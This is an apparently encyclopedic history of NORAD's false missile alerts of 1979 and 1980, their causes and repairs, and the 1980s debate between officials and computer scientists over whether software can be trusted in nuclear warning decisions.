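# NORAD's false missile alerts and the 1980s debate over computers and nuclear war

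## The missile warning system and its false alerts of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint command of the United States and Canada that watches for attack by missiles and aircraft. During the Cold War it worked from a center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, where computers collected reports from satellites and radars and sent warnings to the headquarters that controlled American nuclear forces. On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, those computers sent out false indications of a large Soviet missile attack.

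Newspapers soon reported the alerts, which supplied much of the evidence for a dispute that lasted through the 1980s. Computer scientists, accident researchers and one private citizen who went to court argued that nuclear decisions must not depend on software. Officials replied that people had caught the errors and that engineers could fix them. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to build defenses against missiles, and the dispute spread to the software needed to run them.

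Both camps relied heavily on one public account, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, in which Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the Senate Armed Services Committee how the warning system worked and what had gone wrong in June. Papers the government has since declassified add detail to that account and contradict it in a few places.

### From the sensors to the command posts

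The earliest sign of a launch came from satellites whose infrared sensors could detect a burning missile motor within seconds. Computers had to process the signal, so usable data took some minutes to arrive, as Borning explained in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). Radars provided the next warning. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) in Alaska, Greenland and Britain scanned for intercontinental missiles from Soviet territory. Newer radars named PAVE PAWS covered the Atlantic and Pacific approaches against missiles from submarines, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. Another radar, PARCS, detected intercontinental missiles near the end of their flight.

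The system used both satellites and radars to reduce the risk of a false alarm. Satellites detect a missile's infrared signal, but various things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals, and a satellite sensitive enough to miss no launch will also pick up many of these. Radars track solid objects in flight, so a false infrared signal is unlikely to have a matching radar track. The rule that both kinds of sensor should confirm an attack is called dual phenomenology. This delays confirmation, since the radars can report only some minutes after the satellites.

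Warning times were short. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and BMEWS could detect it about halfway through its flight. A missile from a submarine near the coast took less time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, gives a warning time of three to seven minutes for the radars that first covered such launches. Missiles from submarines could also destroy many of the radars and command posts, so officers had to assume that the whole system would be available only briefly.

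Four command posts received the warnings: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate center at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS fed all four posts directly. The other sensors, including BMEWS, fed only NORAD, which analyzed their data and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. For an attack by land-based missiles, the officer could check NORAD's figures against the satellite data but not against the BMEWS radar data.

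NORAD's own share of the work ran on a system named 427M. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in it. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes three segments: one tracked objects in space, one processed the warning data, and one handled every message in and out of the mountain. The auditors judged the message segment the most critical. The program was also late, and NORAD was still developing and testing 427M while relying on it for live warning.

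### Conferences, bombers and the decision to launch

When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts joined a missile display conference, the first of three levels of conference call. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order early measures to help the forces survive, such as launching airborne command posts. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have added the president, but nobody had convened one by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater wrote.

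SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of missile attack, without waiting for any conference. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, explained that SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 kept them on the ground and relied on warning coming early enough for them to escape. Crews therefore had to react to every warning, however unlikely.

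Missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled, which makes the decision to fire them much harder. Borning defines launch on warning as launching retaliatory missiles because sensors indicate that enemy missiles are on the way, before any of the attacking warheads has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after positive verification that it has taken place. Launch on warning attracted planners on both sides because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos, and launching early would leave the attacker with empty silos to hit. It also makes the decision to retaliate depend on the warning system. William Odom, then military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted the opposite. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written just after the June alerts, he argued for forces that could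 survive even a very large attack and answer at a time of the president's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Whether the United States had a policy of launching on warning also became a matter of dispute.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on to Brzezinski the explanation of the November 1979 false alert that Brown had written for Carter. A test attack scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display, and the system, as designed, automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not tell at once that these were spurious.

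Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had the direct sensor feeds, and within a minute they noticed that the data did not fit a mass attack. The satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles, though both were working normally. The officers on the threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. By then ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president on board.

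Later accounts often describe a larger alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews were put on heightened alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered increased alert measures for any US nuclear force. His memorandum, written within two weeks of the event, is the better evidence. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, and the later accounts may have combined the two episodes.

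The cause is less certain than the usual account, in which somebody loaded the wrong tape. According to Borning, a test tape was running on a computer that had been connected to the live warning system through human error. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), reported to the Air Force chief of staff that tests had failed to reproduce exactly how a device called the Message Generator Recorder had malfunctioned. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. The National Security Archive therefore treats the "wrong tape" account as a distortion. In its account, software simulating a Soviet attack was being used to test the 427M computers, and its output passed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request had failed for lack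 of funds.

### The failed chip of May and June 1980

The trouble of 1980 began on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds and, at nearly the same time, the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone could act on them, and NORAD opened a technical investigation. These details come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum that Brown sent Carter on 7 June. The public did not learn of the May event for decades.

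At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it quickly reached 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no indication of a launch. SAC's duty controller nonetheless sent the alert crews to their aircraft with orders to start engines, less than two minutes after the first display. The screen then cleared. SAC's commander told the crews to shut down their engines but stay aboard.

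Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen filled again, this time with 2,020 land-based missiles that BMEWS had supposedly detected. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles. The duty officer there convened a missile display conference, and the display soon changed to 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had apparently hit their targets.

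By this stage, according to Hart and Goldwater, every command post was convinced that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which the senators described as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference brings routines of its own. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off in Hawaii and stayed up for several hours. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post had already taxied into position near Washington; according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon, a senior watch officer ordered it to hold there. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its own alert a minute later.

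Investigators blamed a 46-cent integrated circuit in a minicomputer that formatted the results of NORAD's analysis as messages for the other command posts. The machine transmitted constantly, even when there was nothing to report, so that the receiving posts could tell their lines were open. The designers had given these filler messages the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so a field of 000 could become 002 or 200. The bad digits appeared at random, in different parts of the message and at different command posts.

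Two further features of the design let the error through. First, as Borning pointed out, the messages carried none of the standard codes for detecting errors. With such a code, the sender computes a short check value from the message's content and attaches it. The receiver repeats the computation, and a mismatch shows that the message has changed in between. Second, before June 1980 NORAD could not see what it was transmitting to anyone else. Its own screens received their data by a different route, which bypassed the minicomputer, so they never displayed the false figures. When SAC called to ask about 200 missiles, NORAD's officers were looking at different data. The GAO's auditors blamed insufficient software checks of outgoing messages more than the chip.

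The chip explanation is well supported but not quite complete. A stray 2 explains the displays of 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, but it does not obviously explain the 9,000 shown on 28 May or the 6 shown at the Pentagon on 6 June. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation point. Still, Ford Aerospace and NORAD's engineers concluded in a review that the chip was the cause, and Budura (1980), in the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, noted that all three events had occurred with the same configuration of computers.

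After the alert of 3 June, NORAD deliberately kept its computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. It also installed a program to catch the false data, but when the error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, the program did not catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first display. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the data, and the conference ended about two minutes later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the incident began. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

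### How long the alerts lasted, and who got the phone call

Accounts of 3 June give its length as anything from about three minutes to more than thirty, depending on what they measure. The figures of 32 and 33 minutes run from the first false display to the formal end of the conference and of SAC's alert. Borning wrote that the alert was over after three minutes and 12 seconds, which cannot cover the same period because the Pentagon's screen showed nothing threatening for the first twelve minutes. That figure is much closer to Brown's statement, in his memorandum of 13 June, that the appropriate officers recognized the indication as false "within 2-3 minutes". The officers may therefore have known very early that the warning was false, although the alert did not formally end for another half hour.

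Sources also differ on the timing of the November alert, though by less. Brown gives a figure of under six minutes. According to an Air Force history note, *November 9, 1979*, test data flowed for three minutes and NORAD reached its assessment after eight.

Sources disagree about the date of the best-known anecdote about the false alerts. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed the call on 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June date, when the first false display appeared at 2:26 a.m., and so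 does the figure of 2,200, which contains only 2s and zeros.

### Doubtful detections and computer faults

Hart and Goldwater also counted how often each kind of conference took place.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

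The routine conferences averaged about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. According to the senators, all 3,703 routine conferences were caused by either a real physical event detected by a sensor or a change in how the sensors were set up, not by computer errors. Soviet test launches, which Brown estimated at 50 to 60 a year, were one regular source. Officers could dismiss most of these quickly because the missiles were flying in a harmless direction.

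Two of the four threat assessment conferences arose from sensors that had detected something real. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a submarine-launched missile. Hart and Goldwater attributed the report to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, written the same day, Odom (1979) described picking up the phone at four in the morning and hearing NORAD repeat its "high confidence" in the system, with four or five minutes left before impact. Odom thought the Pentagon's duty officer should, strictly, have brought in Brzezinski and Brown, but he held back because no second radar confirmed the track. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) reported that the cause was still undetermined and that a decaying space object looked less likely than before, so the senators' explanation may have been premature.

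The other sensor case came on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that, for one of the missiles, the computers projected a range of possible impact points that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear the missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

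The remaining two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, were held when the sensors had detected nothing and the false data came from inside NORAD's own equipment. The GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June, apparently by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, places the alert below that level, and Budura's chronology shows only a missile display conference.

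Later commentators often confuse doubtful detections with computer faults, and so count the thousands of conferences as thousands of computer failures. The two problems require different checks. A second sensor can settle whether a flash of heat was a missile, but it cannot prevent a fault in the message that carries the sensors' results. Officers can catch that fault only by comparing the message with the original sensor data.

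NORAD kept no records of computer faults before June 1980, so nobody knows exactly how common they were. Its spokesmen told the senators that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. The declassified papers suggest that this estimate was low, at least for 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases from March of that year. On 5 March, during a trial of a new PAVE PAWS site, the computer treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out test data as real. Each incident led to a missile display conference and went no further. Together with the three chip failures, these made five false indications without any real detection between 5 March and 6 June. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) records an earlier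 case, a threat assessment conference in June 1978 that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in the PARCS radar system.

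## The official view: people caught the errors

Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that the June alerts had brought the United States close to nuclear war. In their view "the total system worked properly" because people had recognized the machines' information as false before anyone did something irrevocable. The senators argued that missile warning required computers and fast communications, and that such a complicated task was bound to produce some errors. But trained people judged the data at every step, and only they could order a response.

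Brown made a similar argument to Carter on 13 June. He said that missiles fly so fast that the warning system has to be partly automatic, and that the automatic parts will sometimes mislead. The Defense Department had therefore built in human safeguards, which Brown was confident would "catch all false-alerts", whatever their cause. He said there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

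Brown meant these sentences as answers to questions about the alerts, and they are more reassuring than what he had told Carter six days earlier. In the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June, he called the situation "very serious", wrote that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and wanted to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". But he was confident in private too that the human safeguards had worked well and that the United States would not take offensive action on false information.

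### How officers recognized the false data

The senators listed three reasons why officers dismissed the June data within minutes. First, the sensors detected nothing. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, sensor indicators appeared on the same boards as the computer's figures, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

Second, the figures did not fit a real attack. Satellites would have detected the launches first, and the radars would have followed in a predictable order. The June figures instead jumped, disappeared and then returned showing a different kind of missile. Third, the command posts had conflicting information, which pointed to a fault in the equipment between them.

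The November 1979 alert was harder to recognize as false. Its data came from a simulated attack, so they formed a plausible pattern, and they appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time as at NORAD. The only sign of error was that the sensors had detected no attack. Officers still judged the warning false in under six minutes. NORAD's briefers later told Hart that almost from the outset their officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning, according to a message that the National Security Archive published. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that many officers took the June alert less seriously than the November one.

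Brown drew strong conclusions from the November alert. In the memorandum that Odom passed on, he told Carter that the system corrects errors before they "cascade in a dangerous way", and Brzezinski summed this up in his covering note as a vindication. According to a later headline in the National Security Archive's posting of the Brzezinski papers, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was underway. If true, this would overturn the official account, but it does not fit Brown's memorandum, NORAD's briefing of Hart or the fact that nobody called a missile attack conference, and it may simply be a mistake.

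The Mount Hebo report of October 1979 gives the official view less support, because a sensor was wrong and NORAD expressed high confidence in it. Odom said the Pentagon's duty officer held back partly because there was no second radar track and partly because the predicted time of impact was passing. He added that the White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and the president at once, but the data were too uncertain for anyone to act on them with confidence. The officers caught the error partly by waiting, which is safe only if nobody feels obliged to fire before the missiles land.

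### Why starting engines is not a step toward launch

Critics said the bomber crews' response proved that the false data had set nuclear forces in motion. Hart and Goldwater answered that SAC's order was "a prudent step" because bombers have so little time to escape that SAC's commander needs the authority to get them ready on an unconfirmed warning. Sending the bombers to attack would take many further steps, all under the control of senior civilian and military leaders. Brown added that crews often practiced starting their engines, and that these measures were not "even the beginning" of retaliation.

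The argument depends on comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Starting engines on a false warning wastes fuel and alarms people, but the crews can shut them down again. If officers ignore a true warning, the country could lose its bomber force. It therefore makes sense to require much less evidence for steps that officers can reverse than for steps they cannot. The computers that reported the attack also could not launch missiles. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Navy lieutenant's thesis, stressed that a completely different computer system controlled the launch procedure.

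### What the repairs fixed

After November 1979, NORAD forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the live system without advance coordination and warning. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. NORAD then built a test facility outside the mountain, with no electrical connection to the live system, which began operating on 29 September 1980. It was a working equivalent of the 427M system, so engineers could test new software under heavy load without touching the live system. This kept test data from leaking into the live system as it had in November, whether through a person's error or a computer's, but it could not stop someone at a distant sensor site from sending out test data as real, as the operator in Australia had done in March 1980.

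The June failure needed several repairs, since the bad digits had passed every point at which someone might have stopped them:

- **Corrupted messages.** NORAD added software that traced each message through its preparation to make sure that what went out matched what had come in. It also added two of the error-detecting codes that the messages had lacked, parity checks and a cyclic redundancy check. A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A cyclic redundancy check treats the message as one long polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and attaches the remainder. A stray 2 would then almost certainly give the receiver a different remainder.
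- **Filler messages that looked like warnings.** The constant messages that tested the lines now reported only the state of the lines. They no longer had a field for the number of missiles, so a stray digit could not turn one into an attack.
- **NORAD's ignorance of its own output.** A new display showed NORAD's officers what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm went off whenever a message with missile numbers left the mountain. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.
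- **SAC's automatic reaction.** Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's figures with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The command posts also kept a telephone line open so that they could identify false displays quickly.

These measures would probably have stopped the June alerts early. But error-detecting codes only detect changes to a message in transit. The simulated attack of November was false before it reached the message equipment, so it would have passed such a check. SAC's comparison was also incomplete, because the BMEWS data still went only to NORAD.

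### The auditors' diagnosis

GAO's auditors supported the claim that engineers could fix the system. In 1981 they called the November and June failures preventable and traced them to faulty procedures and missing software checks. But they did not call doubtful sensor detections preventable, and these could happen again because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

The auditors also explained why the 427M system as a whole had turned out so badly. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told NORAD to use the standard computers of the military's worldwide command network. Those machines were poorly suited to handling events as they happened. Adapting their software to do so took nearly a quarter of NORAD's software resources, and NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. The management structure was just as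 unsuitable, because eight contractors answered to four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The program was five years late and, by the Air Force inspector general's estimate, $80 million to $100 million over budget.

Hart and Goldwater had partly blamed purchasing rules under which the Air Force bought warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the delays or the false alerts. It recommended better management and computers chosen for the job. NORAD had already taken over all the contracts and planned to replace the whole system between 1986 and 1988.

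Four years later, GAO's head, Bowsher (1985), told a House subcommittee in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the fixes for the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities had cost over $16 million. NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind the earlier alerts, but "false events have not stopped". Bowsher also judged the old alerts more severely than the senators had, saying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

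NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts did not process data identically, so they could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained. They weakened one of the main repairs, which now required SAC's officers to compare two sets of figures. A mismatch could mean either that something had failed or that two working computers were using different methods.

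The replacement of NORAD's computers was also behind schedule. In 1982 the Defense Department had promised new ones by 1987, but it now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. The Joint Chiefs had allowed NORAD to stop using the standard machines in 1981, but NORAD was still using them, and their parts were becoming obsolete. NORAD had made some progress, with backup systems that could bypass the 427M entirely and an uninterruptible power supply nearly ready. Still, Bowsher complained that solutions "always seem to be a few years away". The delay didn't prove that the problem was unfixable, but it meant that the country would depend on its officers to catch errors for years longer than planned.

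### The record after 1980

Six months before Bowsher's testimony, Marsh had written that there had been no false alarms since 1980. The two were probably counting different things, since Marsh left out displays that NORAD resolved by its usual procedures before senior officials had to make a decision. Bruce Blair, a researcher cited by the National Security Archive, later wrote that the warning system continued to fail after 1980 but that the failures did not trigger alert measures. Computers still made errors, but people dealt with them sooner, which is what the repairs should have achieved.

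Marsh obtained these figures from NORAD:

| Year | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh attributed the rise in the middle column to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The zeros in the last column are encouraging, but NORAD had also changed its procedure. If a sensor site reported no launch, NORAD's commander would now probably look for a fault instead of going on to a threat assessment conference. An error like that of 3 June might therefore not appear in the last column.

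Marsh also estimated how much protection dual phenomenology gives. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year, based on six threat assessment conferences in six years. If the president waits for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, a mistaken launch requires two false alarms close together. For land-based missiles, Marsh assumed the two alarms must come within 27 minutes of each other, which leaves three minutes of a half-hour flight to carry out the launch order. When false alarms arrive independently at a rate λ, the chance that the next one comes within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when t is short. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005, and the expected wait for a mistaken launch is more than 19,000 years. If the president acts on a single kind of sensor, Marsh's lower limit for the wait falls to one year.

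The larger figure depends on peacetime conditions and on false alarms being independent, but the alarms of 1980 were not independent. One chip caused three false events in ten days. On 3 June, SAC received two warnings that seemed separate, first of submarine-launched missiles and then of land-based ones, but both had the same cause. SAC's direct connection to the sensors protected it.

The record also cannot support Brown's claim that people would catch every false alert. Officers resolved thousands of routine detections correctly, but most of those were easy, and there were few serious cases. Even if officers failed in one serious case out of ten, they would have a slightly better than even chance of getting through six without a failure.

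### Confusion, checklists and real attacks

Hart and Goldwater had their own doubts about the human part of the system. They noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after officers had decided the data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Checklists would be essential under such pressure, but nobody could write one for every situation. The senators were unsure whether training gave officers the right balance between following checklists and using their judgment.

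Brown shared part of this concern, and in the Department of Defense memorandum he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote of a different danger after the November alert, a "complacency" about handling false alerts that disturbed him. Addressing both worries is hard because officers who have learned to doubt their screens are less likely to react to a false attack but more likely to lose time in a real one.

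The senators expected more false alerts even after the repairs, and relied on "the collective judgment of the people manning the system" to deal with them. They also wanted to keep the job of deciding whether an attack was happening separate from that of responding to it, because both would come at a moment of extreme tension. Brown wrote to Carter in July that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, so the country had to keep relying on people. The most defensible version of the official view was that computers would keep failing, but people would have enough time and independent information to notice.

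### Recent defenders

The argument continues in the debate over whether the United States should keep its land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, and he stresses that no missile attack conference has ever taken place. Hart and Goldwater could vouch for this only up to October 1980. For later years, he relies on what people told him over nearly 40 years of seminars on nuclear policy. He also argues that American forces can absorb an attack and respond later. If presidents really would wait, this second argument is a strong defense of the official view, because officers would have far more time to find an error.

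*A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (Costlow, 2024) describes the safeguards on the missiles themselves. Any control center that can launch a missile can also send an order to inhibit its launch, and crews use manual locks and safing pins. The Air Force looks for ways someone might launch a missile without authority, and its rules for nuclear software make it much easier to prevent a launch than to enable one.

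Frank von Hippel, the physicist whose article Costlow was criticizing, replied in *The Author Responds* (2024) that these protections deal with unauthorized launches, but he was worried about a president who has less than ten minutes to decide and gives a valid order because of a false warning. Locks and inhibit orders offer little help in that case, since crews would believe they were carrying out a lawful command. Costlow regards launching under attack as only one of the president's options, but he wants to keep it because it complicates an enemy's planning. As long as a president might use that option, the decision depends on how quickly people can find an error in the warning.

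## The computer scientists' view: reliability cannot be established in advance

The computer scientists who studied the false alerts mostly accepted that the United States had not come close to firing its missiles. They disagreed with officials about how much this proved. Officers had caught a few errors in peacetime, but the computer scientists argued that no one could infer from this, or from any practical amount of testing, that the system would work when a real crisis first strained it.

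### CPSR and its outlets

Many of these critics belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Stanford University Libraries' archive catalogue *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* traces the group to October 1981, when computer scientists from Stanford and Xerox formed a discussion group on the message system of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. They created CPSR in 1982. It incorporated in 1983 and dissolved in May 2013, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019).

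Finn and DuPont, in a history of CPSR, describe its first members as computer scientists worried about nuclear destruction, who analyzed military planning documents and criticized them on technical grounds. This fits the dates better than the account in the Public Sphere Project's dissolution notice, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, which presents the group as a response to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon program to develop artificial intelligence for war. The Pentagon proposed that program only in 1983, after CPSR had formed.

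The argument circulated among doctors as well as programmers. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, presented parts of an early version of his article to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, and the magazine *Computers and People* printed another version in 1985. The full article appeared in February 1987 in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox and a member of CPSR, wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) for the physicians' congress in Budapest, and an ACM newsletter on computers and society published it.

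The RISKS Digest, an electronic newsletter about computer failures, started in August 1985 with Peter Neumann as moderator. Its second issue advertised a paper on nuclear war by CPSR's chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, and carried a court transcript from a lawsuit against launch on warning. Neumann (1985), in *RISKS-1.2*, told readers who found the newsletter one-sided that they must help restore the balance. John McCarthy, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, complained that it listed the risks of using computers and ignored the risks of doing without them. Neumann agreed that inaction could be dangerous, and pointed to three lobstermen who had died in a storm that forecasters missed because nobody had repaired a weather buoy.

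These critics knew one another well. In his acknowledgments, Borning thanks Neumann, David Parnas, who was the best-known critic of the software for missile defense, and the plaintiff in the lawsuit. Their agreement therefore counts for less than if they had reached the same view independently, and the argument has to be judged on its merits.

### Borning's argument

Borning argued that there was considerable doubt whether military computers could be reliable enough, and he thought that doubt was sufficient without proof that they would fail. A failure that helped to start a nuclear war would be worse than any other computer failure, so these systems had to meet a higher standard of reliability than any others. This argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to depend on them.

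He then described the ways a system can fail. Parts break, as the chip at NORAD did. Manufacturers can make each part very reliable, but in a large system some part will eventually fail, so engineers add spare units and circuits that compare their results. This redundancy helps, but it makes the system more complex, which creates new opportunities for error. It also works only if the spares fail independently. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, one fire in a tray of electrical cables disabled many of the safety systems meant to back one another up.

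Software fails because people make mistakes when they design, write and repair it, not because it wears out. Usually nobody understands all of a large program. Borning quoted an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of repairs introduce a new error, and noted that managers often gave repairs to junior or less skilled programmers. Operators make mistakes too, especially under stress.

Borning thought the worst errors were those in the specification, the written statement of what a program is supposed to do. Whoever writes it must foresee every circumstance in which people might use the system and decide what the system should do in each. Borning considered this unrealistic for a very complex system. Testing does not solve the problem, because designers test for the circumstances they have already thought of, and the most serious failures come from those they have not. Confidence therefore has to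 come from long use under real conditions.

A nuclear warning system can get only part of such use. NORAD's computers ran every day in peacetime, but the government also expected them to work during a confrontation with both superpowers' forces on alert. Nobody could responsibly stage such confrontations repeatedly for practice. Officers had never even convened a missile attack conference. Experience also goes out of date, since new weapons require new specifications, and each change can open a new gap.

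Borning still thought that ordinary modern engineering methods could improve NORAD a great deal, because a system that sent critical data without error checks in 1980 was well behind the state of the art. He gave other examples of bad practice. During exercises in 1977, only 38 percent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command network succeeded. When the writer Daniel Ford asked a general at NORAD to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon, the general picked it up and nothing happened. He later explained that he had not known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

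Borning and the government's auditors therefore agreed that the failures of 1979 and 1980 were preventable. Those failures are rather weak evidence for Borning's larger claim, because known techniques would have stopped most of them. He needed other cases to show that good engineering can also fail.

### The moon, a network and a space shuttle

On 5 October 1960, the new BMEWS radar at Thule, Greenland, detected what seemed to be a large Soviet missile attack. According to Borning, the warning system rated the attack 99.9 percent certain. The radar's signals had bounced off the rising moon, a possibility nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave.

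Smith writes that officers did not believe the warning because the equipment had only just gone into service, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. None of these facts came from the radar or its computers. Smith adds that an attempt to override the mistake failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. He and Borning both cite a book by Edmund Berkeley, which Smith says relied on newspaper stories from that December, so the details are secondhand.

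The figure of 99.9 percent, if accurate, could only measure how well the echoes matched an attack compared with the other explanations the designers had allowed for. They had not allowed for the moon, so a high figure could not rule out that the echoes came from it.

The Thule case shows that competent designers can miss something obvious. But the moon rises every day, and Borning admitted that routine operation soon exposes an error of this kind. An oversight that matters only when hundreds of bombers are on alert and both sides are moving submarines would not show up in routine operation.

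His second case was the ARPANET, the Defense Department's computer network. Its designers intended that no single hardware fault could bring down the whole network, but in October 1980 one did. An unusual malfunction made a high-priority process run out of control and consume the resources other processes needed. The network had run for several years before this weakness appeared.

The third case was a fault that arose from the first space shuttle's redundant computers, which were supposed to make it safe. Four main computers ran the same software, and a fifth ran a different system as a backup. When programmers corrected an earlier timing error, they introduced a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would be out of step when switched on. This happened just before the first launch and delayed it.

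Testers could easily miss a fault that has a 1 in 67 chance of appearing at each start-up. The chance of missing it in n start-ups is (66/67)^n, which is still about one half after 46 start-ups. A team would have to switch the computers on about 200 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

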